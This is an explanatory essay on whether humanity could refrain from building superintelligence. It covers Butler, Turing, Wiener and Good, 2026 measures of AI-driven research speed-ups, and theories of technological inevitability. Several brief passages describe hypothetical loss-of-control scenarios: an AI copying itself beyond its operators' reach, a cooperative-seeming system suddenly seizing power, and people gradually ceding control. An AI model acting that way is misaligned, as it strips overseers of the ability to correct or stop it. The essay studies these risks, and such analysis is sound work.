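# Could humanity choose not to build machines more capable than itself?

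## The worry, and the different things a choice could mean

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all cognitive work. No such system exists at the end of 2026, though several companies openly aim to build one. The worry about superintelligence is far older than those companies. It is usually that machines could outdo people at the things that give people their power, that people could then be unable to correct or stop the machines, and that someone will build them even if nobody wants that outcome.

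That sentence runs together three claims, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

- The capability claim: machines can exceed human abilities across nearly all cognitive work.
- The control claim: if machines do exceed human abilities, people may lose control, meaning that they can no longer correct, stop or replace the systems that shape their future.
- The inevitability thesis: if a technology is possible and useful, people will build it whatever anyone intends.

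Any one of these claims can be true while the other two are false. For example, only the capability claim would be true if superintelligence were possible, its makers could always switch it off, and governments still banned it to keep one company from owning most of the economy.

The control claim is conditional, so it can be true even if the machine never exists. An engineer can correctly warn that a bridge would collapse under a thousand-tonne lorry when nobody can build such a lorry and nobody has to try. Similarly, human intelligence might be near the upper limit of what is possible, and it could still be true that a machine far above that limit would escape its makers' control.

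Machines more capable than humans cannot be inevitable if they are impossible, so the inevitability thesis can stand alone only in its general form. Even if AI levels off at roughly human ability, and even if greater ability would not make a machine harder to switch off, firms might still automate most office work against the wishes of most people, because any firm that held back would lose its customers.

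Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, sorted expert statements into three camps. Believers in "dominance" expect superintelligence soon and think its operators will keep it under control, so whoever builds it first can overpower everyone else. Believers in "extinction" also expect it soon but think people will lose control of it. Believers in "replacement" expect AI to take over a large share of human work without overturning the economy or the military balance. News of rapid progress therefore gives a government a reason to hurry if it believes in dominance and a reason to stop if it believes in extinction. None of these beliefs determines whether anyone has to build superintelligence.

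### Control of a machine and control of a technology

"Control" has two meanings here. Control over a particular system means that its operators can correct, stop or replace it. Control over the course of technology means that people can determine which systems are built next, or whether any are. A company may have the first kind without the second if its engineers can shut down today's model within minutes but feel bound to train a successor because a rival is training one. The reverse could happen if governments agreed to halt all new development but a system already in use had copied itself out of its operators' reach.

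Accounts of how people might lose control differ in the same way. At one end of the range that Amadori and colleagues describe, a single system that had seemed cooperative suddenly seizes power. At the other end, people cede control bit by bit as AI systems replace them in economic, political and social roles. This gradual loss could happen even if the machines were cheaper than people but no better, and no machine would have to disobey anyone. People could still switch off any one system, but switching off all of them would also stop the supply of food and money.

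The arrival of superintelligence and the loss of control are separate events, so a forecaster can give them separate odds. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, wrote in November 2026 that superintelligence able to automate all AI research was slightly less likely than not to arrive in 2027. He called a loss of control over the future that year realistic but unlikely.

### Frontier models at the end of 2026

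An AI model today is a very long list of numbers, together with a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Training sets the numbers. A computer runs the model on a vast supply of examples and practice tasks, scores each output, and shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have scored better. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. As a rule of thumb, they estimate it by multiplying how many adjustable numbers the model has by how many word fragments are in the training text, and then by six. A model with 100 billion adjustable numbers and 10 trillion fragments of training text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

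A frontier model is one of the most capable general models in existence at a given time, including models that outsiders have never used. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies hold internal models more powerful than the ones they sell. A company that decides not to release a model can still build it and use it for its own research.

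The best-known measure of how capable these systems are comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which a model succeeds half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the time horizon as about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). METR's confidence interval for the last figure ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving too few harder ones to establish an upper limit. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks in its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable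 Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful. Results from ordinary work look more modest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its own agents succeeded on 35% of research tasks of four to eight hours in October, up from 13% in March. By that estimate, agents were still failing at most day-length tasks eight months after an older model from another company had reached a 12-hour time horizon on METR's benchmark.

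In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that benchmark trends badly overstate what AI can do in real work, and that the gap is widening. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives a statistical reason for caution about the trend line. He reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Still, OpenAI's success rate on real work nearly tripled in seven months, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that progress has stalled.

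The measurement that caused the most alarm in late 2026 concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the same. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and concluded on 5 November that progress there was running at very roughly twice its earlier pace, mostly because of help from AI. thezvi gives the range of uncertainty as about 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The same article quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who saw a "reasonable chance" of mass death or an overthrown government within six months. The article treats so early a date as an outlier,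 since most people who fear such an outcome expect the danger to be some years off.

### Four ways of not building it, and who could choose them

"Choosing not to" can mean never building superintelligence, delaying it, capping capability, or building it only under certain conditions. People often misunderstand each other because they mix these up.

Never building machines more capable than ourselves is a form of relinquishment, the deliberate giving up of a technology or of the knowledge needed for it. It has to hold for all time and against everyone who ever acquires the means. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers allowed that people might block the development of human-level AI by legal, financial or military means, but he doubted that they could do so indefinitely. His doubt applies to a permanent ban but not to one lasting twenty years.

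Some forms of delay are stricter than others. A pause is a temporary stop to some or all development of more capable models. A moratorium is a stop that states agree to or impose, and it lasts until specified conditions are met. Pacing slows the growth of capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. A delay can succeed even if someone eventually builds a machine more capable than humans, as long as people have used the time to make it safer.

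A cap lets development continue up to a ceiling, which might be an amount of training compute, a test score, or a kind of system. Chalmers considered a cap on the kind of system, which would allow only machines that answer questions or carry out set tasks and have no goals of their own. He thought it would be a useful first step but probably unstable in the long run, since someone would eventually make machines without the restriction. Regulators also cannot enforce a cap on tested ability if nobody knows how to measure that ability, a problem that METR's difficulties illustrate.

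Building under conditions means that a developer may go ahead once it has shown, for example, that it can reliably shut the system down. If no developer can meet the condition, the rule works as a ban. But Chalmers expected that where financial, intellectual or military competition drives the work, developers would tend to ignore constraints that slow them down.

Researchers, firms and states could each choose not to build such machines, but their choices would differ in reach. A researcher can refuse the work or resign, which changes the outcome only if few others have the same skills. A firm can stop while its rivals carry on. A state can bind every firm on its territory but has much less control over firms abroad. All states together could cover everyone if they could agree and check on each other. Humanity has no governing body or vote of its own, so humanity choosing would mean that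 enough of these parties made compatible choices.

Whether one party holds back can depend on what it expects the others to do. When Chalmers discussed the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, they considered whether the US government might try to prevent human-level AI because of the danger. They agreed that it would not, because prevention at home would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first, and the US government would see a Chinese system as far more dangerous than an American one. One conversation is weak evidence of what governments would do, but a government could follow this reasoning without any enthusiasm for the technology.

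### Brakes that people choose and brakes that they do not

Chalmers argued that an intelligence explosion, a runaway sequence in which each generation of machines designs a more capable one, will happen "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Prinz (2013), in a commentary on Chalmers's paper, therefore described its conclusion as likely but not quite inevitable. Someone can accept Chalmers's whole argument and still reject the inevitability thesis.

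Chalmers sorted the possible obstacles into three groups: structural, correlation and manifestation obstacles.

A structural obstacle would make the runaway process impossible. Human intelligence may already be close to the maximum, people may be unable to make anything cleverer than themselves, or the gains may shrink with each generation. If every generation is 10% more capable than the one before, ability exceeds 100 times its starting level after 49 generations. If the gains instead run 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, ability levels off about 21% above the start. Chalmers thought steady gains plausible because small differences in design ability among humans seem to produce large differences in what they design. Thorstad (2022) replies in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the growth assumptions behind the idea are scientifically implausible and that Chalmers's defence of them fails.

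With a correlation obstacle, some ability undergoes runaway growth, but the abilities that matter do not grow with it. Machines might become ever better at programming without becoming better at science, war or politics. In METR's November results, machines were strong on tasks that a computer can check and weak on judgment. This is consistent with the early stage of such an obstacle, but also with judgment merely lagging.

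With a manifestation obstacle, the capacity exists but nobody uses it. Chalmers divided these obstacles into situational and motivational defeaters. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a disaster like global war or a shortage of a resource like energy. He noted that most feedback loops in nature run down for lack of resources, but he expected foreseeable energy supplies to last through many generations of machines. Motivational defeaters are disinclination, where people do not want to build the machines, and active prevention, where they stop others from building them.

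This classification helps separate brakes that people choose from brakes that they do not. Structural limits, missing correlations, disasters and shortages all work without a decision. Chalmers did not list social inertia, the slowness with which people, firms and institutions change their habits to use something new. It is also unchosen, because it comes from millions of small decisions, hardly any of which concern superintelligence. Active prevention is fully a choice. Disinclination falls somewhere between, since a public that loses interest in a technology may stop it without deciding to. Chalmers also counted as motivational the possibility that advanced machines would decline to create successors, perhaps because they saw no advantage in it. In that case the sequence would end through a choice, though not necessarily a human one.

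The difference matters because rivalry cannot undo a brake that needs no agreement, but nobody can time such a brake. People can direct a brake they choose, but they have to worry about anyone who does not join in. Chalmers considered an extreme case in which a single machine of greater than human intelligence strongly values making still greater ones. He thought that if this machine came first, it might well defeat everyone else's restraint, but if it came later, other machines of similar ability might hold it in check. He judged motivational defeaters the most likely obstacles to an intelligence explosion, but thought it far from obvious that there would be any.

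## The first arguments that machines would overtake people, 1863 to 1965

The idea of an intelligence explosion dates from the 1960s, but the broader argument that machines will overtake people is about a century older. Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, made it under the pen name Cellarius in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the Christchurch newspaper *The Press*. The letter appeared on 13 June 1863, less than four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*.

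### Butler's letter of 1863

Butler began by observing that machines had gone from the lever to the Great Eastern, a giant steamship of the day, while animals and plants had hardly changed. He treated machines as a new kingdom of life in which human use takes the place of natural selection. People keep and improve the useful machines and abandon the rest, so watches might one day drive clocks to extinction. People were also giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, which he thought would serve them as intellect serves us. If machines improve quickly and people hardly at all, machines eventually get ahead, however far back they start. Butler expected this to take ages but thought that no philosophical mind could doubt the outcome.

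The conclusion follows only if both rates continue and measure the same thing. A steamship's greater power than a horse is not evidence that it has better judgment, and the self-regulation Butler had seen was the kind that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. He had evidence that some abilities of machines were growing rapidly, and he assumed that the rest would follow.

His other argument was about dependence, and it applies even if machines aren't clever. Because machines rely on people to build, fuel and repair them, Butler inferred that they would treat us kindly, as farmers treat livestock, and that we would probably be better off that way than we are now. But every day more people spent their working lives tending machines, so people depended on machines too. He called for every machine to be destroyed immediately. He wrote that if anyone said this was impossible, that would prove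 our servitude had begun.

The letter is partly a joke, and one passage discusses how unlikely courtship between steam engines seems. Its final point, about whether people can do without the machines, still works as a test for a gradual loss of control.

### The machine ban in *Erewhon*

In his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, Butler developed the letter into the story of a country that had carried out such a destruction of machines. He recalled in a later preface that the letter was the first part of the book he wrote. The narrator translates a scholarly treatise that had set off a revolution in the country about five hundred years before he arrived.

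In *The Book of the Machines*, the treatise's imaginary author insists that he fears the speed at which machines are turning into something else, not any existing machine. He supposes that conscious beings have existed for some twenty million years, and that machines have made most of their progress in the last thousand. He asks what machines will become if the world lasts another twenty million years. He concludes that people should destroy the more advanced machines while they still can, even though those machines are harmless in themselves.

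He then answers the objection that machines exist only to serve us and die out when they stop being useful. He argues that a servant can become a master by steps too small to notice. People gain by improving machines, and those who neglect them fall behind their competitors, so competition among people drives the machines' development. He also answers the objection that machines cannot reproduce. Red clover cannot reproduce without the humble-bee, he says, but nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system, and people could help engines reproduce as the bee helps clover.

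His weakest reply is to people who don't mind if machines surpass humanity. They say that the change will take ten thousand years or more, that it will be too gradual to hurt, and that people will be better fed and clothed throughout. He says only that he has nothing in common with anyone who argues this way, and that the thought of his race being surpassed horrifies him. They disagree about what is worth having, and evidence about machines cannot settle that.

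The treatise also explains why the ban could not be total. Its author reckons that people stripped of every tool and all mechanical knowledge would be extinct in six weeks, and that suddenly withdrawing steam power would be like doubling the population with no extra food. He therefore proposes destroying every improvement of the last three hundred years and keeping the rest. The Erewhonians settled on 271 years after long wrangling over a mangle popular with washerwomen, which was just recent enough to be banned. An age limit is easy to apply because nobody has to judge which machines might lead to dangerous ones, but for the same reason it also destroys harmless machines such as the mangle.

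In Butler's novel, a civil war over machines is said to have halved the population. The side that opposed machines fought with every known improvement in weapons and invented several more. After winning, it wrecked the complicated machines, burned every treatise on mechanics and destroyed the engineers' workshops. About three centuries later, antiquarians collected the surviving fragments and worked out what each machine had done, but the ban held because people were no longer interested in using them. The novel isn't evidence of how a real country would behave, but it shows that Butler thought a lasting ban would need people to lose interest in machines rather than forget how they worked.

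In Butler's story, only one opponent of the treatise seriously tried to answer it. He argued that machines are extra limbs, so that a spade lengthens the forearm and a train is a foot that five hundred people can share. On this view, machines cannot overtake people, because every gain in machinery is a gain in human power. This describes a spade well, but it fits less well as machines do more without anyone directing them, the trend that worried the treatise's writer.

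### Turing and Wiener

Alan Turing, the British mathematician and computing pioneer, took up Butler's idea in a talk for *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio programme. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) expected that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip our "feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that we should expect them to take control at some stage, in the way Butler describes in *Erewhon*.

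Butler had only observed that machines were improving faster than people, but Turing gave a reason. Much of what a human expert knows dies with the expert, and students have to learn it again, whereas machines could keep and share what they had learned. Turing did not explain why the cleverer party must end up in control, and he did not think the matter urgent. *Mocking AI Panic* quotes him as calling the prospect remote but "not astronomically remote", and as expecting it within the next millennium if it came at all.

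Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that Butler's warning had become more serious because the machines of 1863 had only power, while the new ones also had a degree of thought. His main example was a program that played checkers (draughts) on IBM computers. It scored each possible move by adding up weighted features, such as the number of pieces gained and how freely the pieces could move. From time to time it stopped playing, reviewed the record of past games, and shifted the weights towards those that were associated with winning. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer.

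Wiener argued that even if people can eventually understand anything their machines do, they may need longer to understand it than the machine needs to finish, just as a driver may see a wall too late to brake. He was answering a common objection that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody has put in, and that a machine must therefore always remain open to human correction. He compared the problem to ataxia, a disorder in which a patient's muscles work but the limbs send back no information about where they are, so the patient falls over. Similarly, a working off switch doesn't help operators who don't know when to press it.

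A machine's speed makes the choice of its purpose critical. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also imagined a machine that learns from war games when to launch missiles. It would have to learn from games because fighting enough real nuclear wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the expense of the country's survival. Wiener wrote that operators who cannot interrupt a machine had better be sure that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire". He had held this view for at least a decade. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* quotes an unpublished 1949 newspaper article in which he predicted that machines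 would do what we ask, not what we ought to ask.

Wiener's third argument compared intelligent machines to slaves. An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but complete intelligence does not go with complete obedience. Wiener suggested that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their duller Roman masters. This argument is weaker than his others because, unlike the bottle factory example, it assumes that the machine has wishes of its own. A Greek slave had wishes before anyone bought him, but Wiener did not show that an intelligent machine would.

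Wiener's warning about control did not depend on machines becoming more intelligent than people. He expected that for a long time the brain would still do better at some level of thinking, though that level might keep rising. In U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* he called the danger essentially one of "intellectual laziness", because some people were so dazzled by the word "machine" that they no longer asked what machines could and could not do. He proposed no ban, but he did question scientists' haste. He wrote that fifty years in the development of science are like a day in a person's life, so a single scientist sees very little of where the work is leading and cannot assume that putting new powers to use faster is better.

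### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program, replied in the same journal on 16 September 1960. According to the extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and, except when it malfunctions, puts out only what people have put in. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or are derived from them by rules the programmer set. Anyone who disagreed, he wrote, must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

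Samuel was right that his program had no will, which counts against the slavery argument but not against the argument about speed and purposes. The factory owner intended maximum output, the machine followed that intention exactly, and he went bankrupt. Samuel and Wiener could both be correct, because Samuel was explaining where a machine's goals come from and Wiener was asking whether people can foresee the results in time.

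Samuel's own program was also awkward for his argument. It came to play at the level of a good county player, far better than he did himself. He had put in the rules for learning but not the skill, at least not in the sense that makes the slogan reassuring. Samuel also offered a choice between magic and a mechanical view of people, and Butler had already made the author of the treatise choose the mechanical view. That author argued that an engine driver can stop the train only when something makes him want to, and that he keeps driving for food and warmth, much as the engine does.

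Two decades later Samuel was still unpersuaded. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, a commentary on an earlier paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had developed an almost paranoid obsession with automation and that his fears had proved largely unjustified. Samuel also criticised Wiener for having been complacent in 1952, partly because Wiener had thought computers would always be severely limited compared with the brain, and for mistaking difficult tasks for impossible ones. Samuel's second criticism weakens his first. Computers had a good record up to 1981, but they were still fairly limited, and Wiener had expected the danger to grow as machines came to operate at higher levels.

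### Good's intelligence explosion

Butler, Turing and Wiener all assumed that people would go on improving the machines. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked as a statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team, asked what would happen when machines took over that job too. According to flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, he gave talks on the subject in 1962 and 1963 and finished a draft in April 1963. He published the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It takes only a few sentences there, but it has four steps when spelled out.

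1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, one that can far surpass the cleverest person in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The ultraintelligent machine could therefore design a better machine than people can.
4. The better machine could design a better one still, and so on, with gains large and quick enough to leave human intelligence far behind.

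The second step is hard to dispute. The third follows fairly easily if the ultraintelligent machine is the best machine people can build, because a machine that designs better than they do should then be able to design one better than itself, unless it is already as good as a machine can be. The first step is a prediction. Good thought designers would need to understand more about the human brain or human thought to achieve it, and he spent much of the paper on a theory of how groups of brain cells store meanings and memories.

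The argument depends most on its fourth step, which is the one Thorstad objects to. The first three steps give at most a series of ever better machines, and such a series can improve forever without exploding. The improvements might shrink, which was one of Chalmers's structural obstacles, or each might take longer than the last. Good wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an explosion, but his premises don't specify how large the gains would be or how long they would take.

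Good reached the opposite conclusion to Butler's, declaring at the start of his paper that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He also wrote that people would never have to invent anything else after it, as long as it was "docile" enough to explain how they could control it. He gave no reason in that sentence to expect docility. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion but doubts that the machine would be docile has a reason to wait. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge later made famous both the idea of the explosion and the claim that nobody could prevent it.

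### How the time per generation decides the outcome

Suppose the first generation of machines designed by machines takes 12 months, and each generation is twice as capable as the one before. How fast capability then grows depends on how long each later generation takes.

| Each generation takes | First four generations (months) | Total for those four | Complete after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
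| Half as long as the last | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | 22.5 months | All of them, by month 24 |
| As long as the last | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 48 months | 10 |
| 1.5 times as long as the last | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 | 97.5 months | 4 |

In the first row, the times never add up to more than 12 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 24 months, however many generations there are. In the second row, ability doubles every year, so it grows exponentially and reaches about a thousand times the starting level in ten years. In the third row, ability also grows without limit, but it reaches only 16 times the starting level in ten years, and the fifth generation arrives after thirteen years. All three rows satisfy Good's first three steps.

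A small change in the ratio greatly changes the total time. All the generations fit within ten years if each takes 10% less time than the last, but they need a hundred years if each takes only 1% less. For most of those hundred years, the process would be hard to tell from steady growth.

The pattern in the first row cannot continue for long. The tenth generation would take about 17 hours and the twentieth about a minute, and nobody can build and test a new system in a minute. If no generation can take less than a month, the process speeds up for four generations and then settles at one a month. That is still about a hundred generations in ten years, but it is no longer an explosion in the mathematical sense. Some recent proposals for waiting periods on self-improvement would set such a minimum deliberately.

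Suppose each generation does research *k* times as fast as the one before it, and the next step needs *d* times as much research because the easy improvements came first. The ratio of each generation's time to the last is then *d*/*k*. If research speed doubles each time, the three rows correspond to steps that need the same amount of research as the last, twice as much, and three times as much. An explosion therefore requires research speed to grow by a larger factor than the amount of research needed.

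### Evidence from AI research in 2026

No machine yet meets Good's definition, but recursive self-improvement could begin without one because it needs only machines that are good at AI research. Companies have begun to measure how much of that research their models do.

Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index in September 2026. According to the index, Claude "led" under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August, with people supervising. Anthropic compiled the figures itself and used its own models to rate the work, so some of the rise may be rating error, though a rise that steep is unlikely to be all error. The share of work that a model leads is also a poor guide to speed. If the 26% were 26% of the time that research takes, and Claude did its part instantly, research would run only 1 ÷ 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast, because people would still need as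 long as before for the rest. Help with the other 74% would increase that speedup, and time spent checking Claude's work would reduce it.

Direct estimates of the pace of progress are more useful here. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical report published with that model in September, Anthropic found no sustained doubling. In November, METR's researchers reported a rough doubling. The two findings could both be right if the speed-up was recent or is near the bottom of METR's range.

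Even a well-established doubling of pace would not settle whether Good's fourth step holds. If generation times keep halving, the pace doubles with each generation after the first. But a company that adopts a very useful tool can also double its pace once and then stay at the new speed, and during the first year the two cases look alike. Cunningham and co-authors judge the feedback loops in AI research "not currently strong enough", but that judgment is about the present and doesn't settle how better models would affect those loops.

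Naam was more sceptical. In September he asked where the intelligence explosion was, and read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI's October estimate counts against that reading. But it is a success rate on day-long tasks, and Good's argument depends on the time from one generation of models to the next. A second doubling of pace that took less time than the first and owed little to extra staff or computers would be much stronger evidence for Good's argument than anything measured so far.

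## The argument that technology is built whatever anyone intends, 1954 to 2026

Good's argument begins with people building an ultraintelligent machine. He wanted them to build it, so he had no reason to ask whether they could refuse. The inevitability thesis is that they could not. Since the 1950s, writers have given different reasons for believing this. Critics often lump these reasons together as "technological determinism", but each implies that something different would have to change before people could stop.

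### Methods that spread because they work

In *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954 and in English ten years later, the French sociologist Jacques Ellul used the word "technique" for any method that people adopt because it is the most efficient one known. Machines are techniques, and so are filing systems and advertising campaigns. Ellul argued that people don't really choose between techniques, because once someone has measured two methods and found one better, the choice is already made, and anyone who prefers the other looks irrational.

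He also argued that technique is self-augmenting. Thousands of people who have never met make small improvements for their own reasons, and nobody intends the combined result. People find uses for each new method that its inventor never thought of, and each method creates problems that take further methods to solve. Cars, for example, created a need for traffic lights, driving tests and motor insurance. Ellul concluded that technical progress within a civilisation is irreversible and tends to grow geometrically.

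However, a method can only be efficient at achieving some goal. Wiener's bottle factory made bottles efficiently but ruined its owner. If developers also aimed to reduce the risk of losing control, the most efficient way to develop AI might be a slow one. Ellul's argument is strongest where the benefits are easy to measure and the risks are not, because people then tend to pursue what they can measure. But in a foreword to the American edition, he wrote that his forecast would fail if a general war broke out, if God intervened, or if enough people recognised the threat to their freedom and decided to change course.

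### A fixed order of inventions

In *Do Machines Make History?*, the American economist Heilbroner (1967) said he believed that societies can advance technologically along only one path, so they cannot reach the steam-mill without passing through the hand-mill, or nuclear power without first mastering electricity. As evidence, he noted that several people often make the same discovery at about the same time, that technology rarely leaps ahead (nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500), and that scientists can predict its general direction decades in advance.

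He gave two causes for the fixed order. The first is knowledge, since people cannot apply what nobody knows. The second is industrial capacity, since a machine remains expensive and impractical until a whole set of industries has matured. Hero of Alexandria described a steam engine in antiquity, but a useful one needed large iron cylinders cast fairly accurately, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton still struggled to fit a piston to a cylinder in the eighteenth century.

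Heilbroner's claim was much weaker than the inevitability thesis. He called his evidence suggestive rather than proof, and he limited the fixed sequence to societies interested in originating and applying productive technology. The sequence sets the order in which technologies arrive, but no society has to pursue them. He ended the article by suggesting that technology drives history most strongly in a particular period, when markets have unleashed technical change and the institutions that could guide it are still rudimentary, which implies that better institutions would weaken the effect.

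### What simultaneous invention shows

The best evidence for a fixed order predates Heilbroner's article. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, among them the calculus and the telephone. They argued that an invention needs able people and a culture that has already produced the invention's ingredients. Able people are always around, so somebody will usually combine the ingredients once they exist.

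*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) gives cases in which people invented the same thing at nearly the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application for the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed notice of an almost identical design the same day.

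These cases are good evidence that inventions rarely depend on one inventor. Suppose ten teams are working on a machine and each has a 20% chance of succeeding within five years, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If one team quits, it falls to 1 − 0.8⁹, or about 87%, so a scientist who says "if I don't, someone else will" is nearly right here. But if nine teams quit, the chance falls to 20%, and if all ten quit, it falls to zero. Hall and Héroult both wanted to make cheap aluminium and nobody was trying to prevent them, so their story isn't evidence of what happens when everyone capable of an invention refuses to pursue it or is stopped by law.

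A list of inventions made twice also leaves out every invention that nobody has made, and nobody knows how many of those there are. *Are technologies inevitable* argues that there may be very many, because inventors combine existing parts and the number of possible combinations grows rapidly as parts are added. A hundred components can form 161,700 different groups of three, and a thousand can form about 166 million. People explore these possibilities rather haphazardly, and a design that gets an early lead, often by luck, may keep it. The essay's second half describes limits to this path dependency.

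Both views could be right about different things. Heilbroner quotes a count of 21 basically different means of flying and four ways to make uranium explosive. Someone trying to prevent human flight in 1900 would have had to block many routes, but someone who only wanted aircraft of a certain kind might have had a good deal of choice. Similarly, superintelligence may be hard to avoid forever, but people could still influence its design.

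### Projects that nobody decided on and nobody can stop

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner asked how technology could be out of control when people make every part of it. He described drift, in which many people make limited decisions and nobody decides on the result. He also described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their goals to suit the means they already have. An organisation that has built a large technical system looks for missions that will use the system, influences the politicians who are supposed to regulate it, and encourages the public to want what it supplies.

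One of Winner's later examples was a mechanical tomato harvester. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) recounts that University of California researchers developed the machine to pick tomatoes cheaply on large farms, and that an estimated 32,000 jobs in the industry disappeared after it spread. An organisation representing farm workers sued university officials for spending tax money on a machine that benefited a few private interests. Many people dismissed the critics as opponents of progress. In Winner's view, the researchers, growers and funders had each done what was normal for them, and no one had plotted against the workers.

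However, somebody approved the harvester's budget. Drift best explains how a society comes to depend on a technology through millions of small purchases, which is how it might gradually lose control. It explains less well why anyone would train a particular frontier model, because a company's leaders have to authorise that in advance and at great expense.

The American historian Thomas Hughes argued that society can easily shape a technical system when it is young, but that the system increasingly shapes society as it matures. He used the term technological momentum for a system's growing resistance to change as money, jobs, skills and rules gather around it. He set out the idea most fully in an essay for *Does Technology Drive History?* (Smith, 1994), which also reprints Heilbroner's article.

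In an earlier article, he had traced this through the German chemical industry. The company BASF learned to make ammonia at very high pressure before the First World War and expanded production during it. When the war ended, its specialised plants and engineers needed new work, so it used the same methods to make methanol and then petrol from coal. The petrol was too expensive to compete with cheap oil, but by then BASF's parent company had invested too much to give it up easily. In 1933, the parent company signed an agreement with the Nazi government that guaranteed a price for the fuel. Nobody in 1913 had intended this outcome, although the managers understood what they were doing at each stage.

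Hughes thought a system with momentum could still change direction if several of its parts came under pressure at once. A rule that cuts off money while leaving thousands of engineers and a supportive ministry in place may achieve little.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge explained why it is difficult to act early. While a technology is new, people could change it cheaply but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have formed around it, and change has become slow and expensive. Collingridge still thought control was possible, and he recommended choosing technologies that people can correct cheaply if they turn out badly, and keeping alternatives available.

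Superintelligence fits Collingridge's dilemma imperfectly, because people have imagined its possible harms and warned about them for well over a century. But the warnings remain contested, and doubters might not be convinced until someone has built a machine that people can no longer switch off. It would then be too late for Collingridge's usual remedy of learning from mistakes and reversing them.

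### Competition that removes those who abstain

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who now works at Google DeepMind, proposed a mechanism that limits where history can go even though people choose freely. He called it military–economic adaptationism. Societies try many arrangements. Those that adopt technologies useful in war or trade tend to grow, conquer their neighbours or attract imitators, while those that abstain tend to shrink, lose wars or change their minds. Over a long enough period, the useful technologies prevail even if most societies disliked them. Dafoe presented this as a large-scale pattern, so a historian studying a single decade or laboratory may still correctly find that personalities and politics decided everything.

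Bertram makes a related Marxist argument in *International Competition in Historical Materialism*, that a higher level of technology increases the chance that a state or culture survives its conflicts with others. Milner and Solstad provide some statistical support in *Technological Change and the International System*. They studied how states have adopted technology over two centuries and found that they do so faster when power is spread among more competing states, which they attribute to leaders' fear of attack or coercion by other countries. Because most of this technology already existed elsewhere, the finding supports Dafoe's claim about adoption better than any claim about invention.

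Selection works faster when the advantage is larger. If two economies start at the same size, and the one that abstains grows by 3% a year while the other grows by 5%, the other is twice as large after 36 years. That gives the first a long time to reconsider or negotiate. If the other grows by 23% a year, it is twice as large in under four years. A government that expected 23% growth would be under far more pressure, even if nobody had yet observed such growth.

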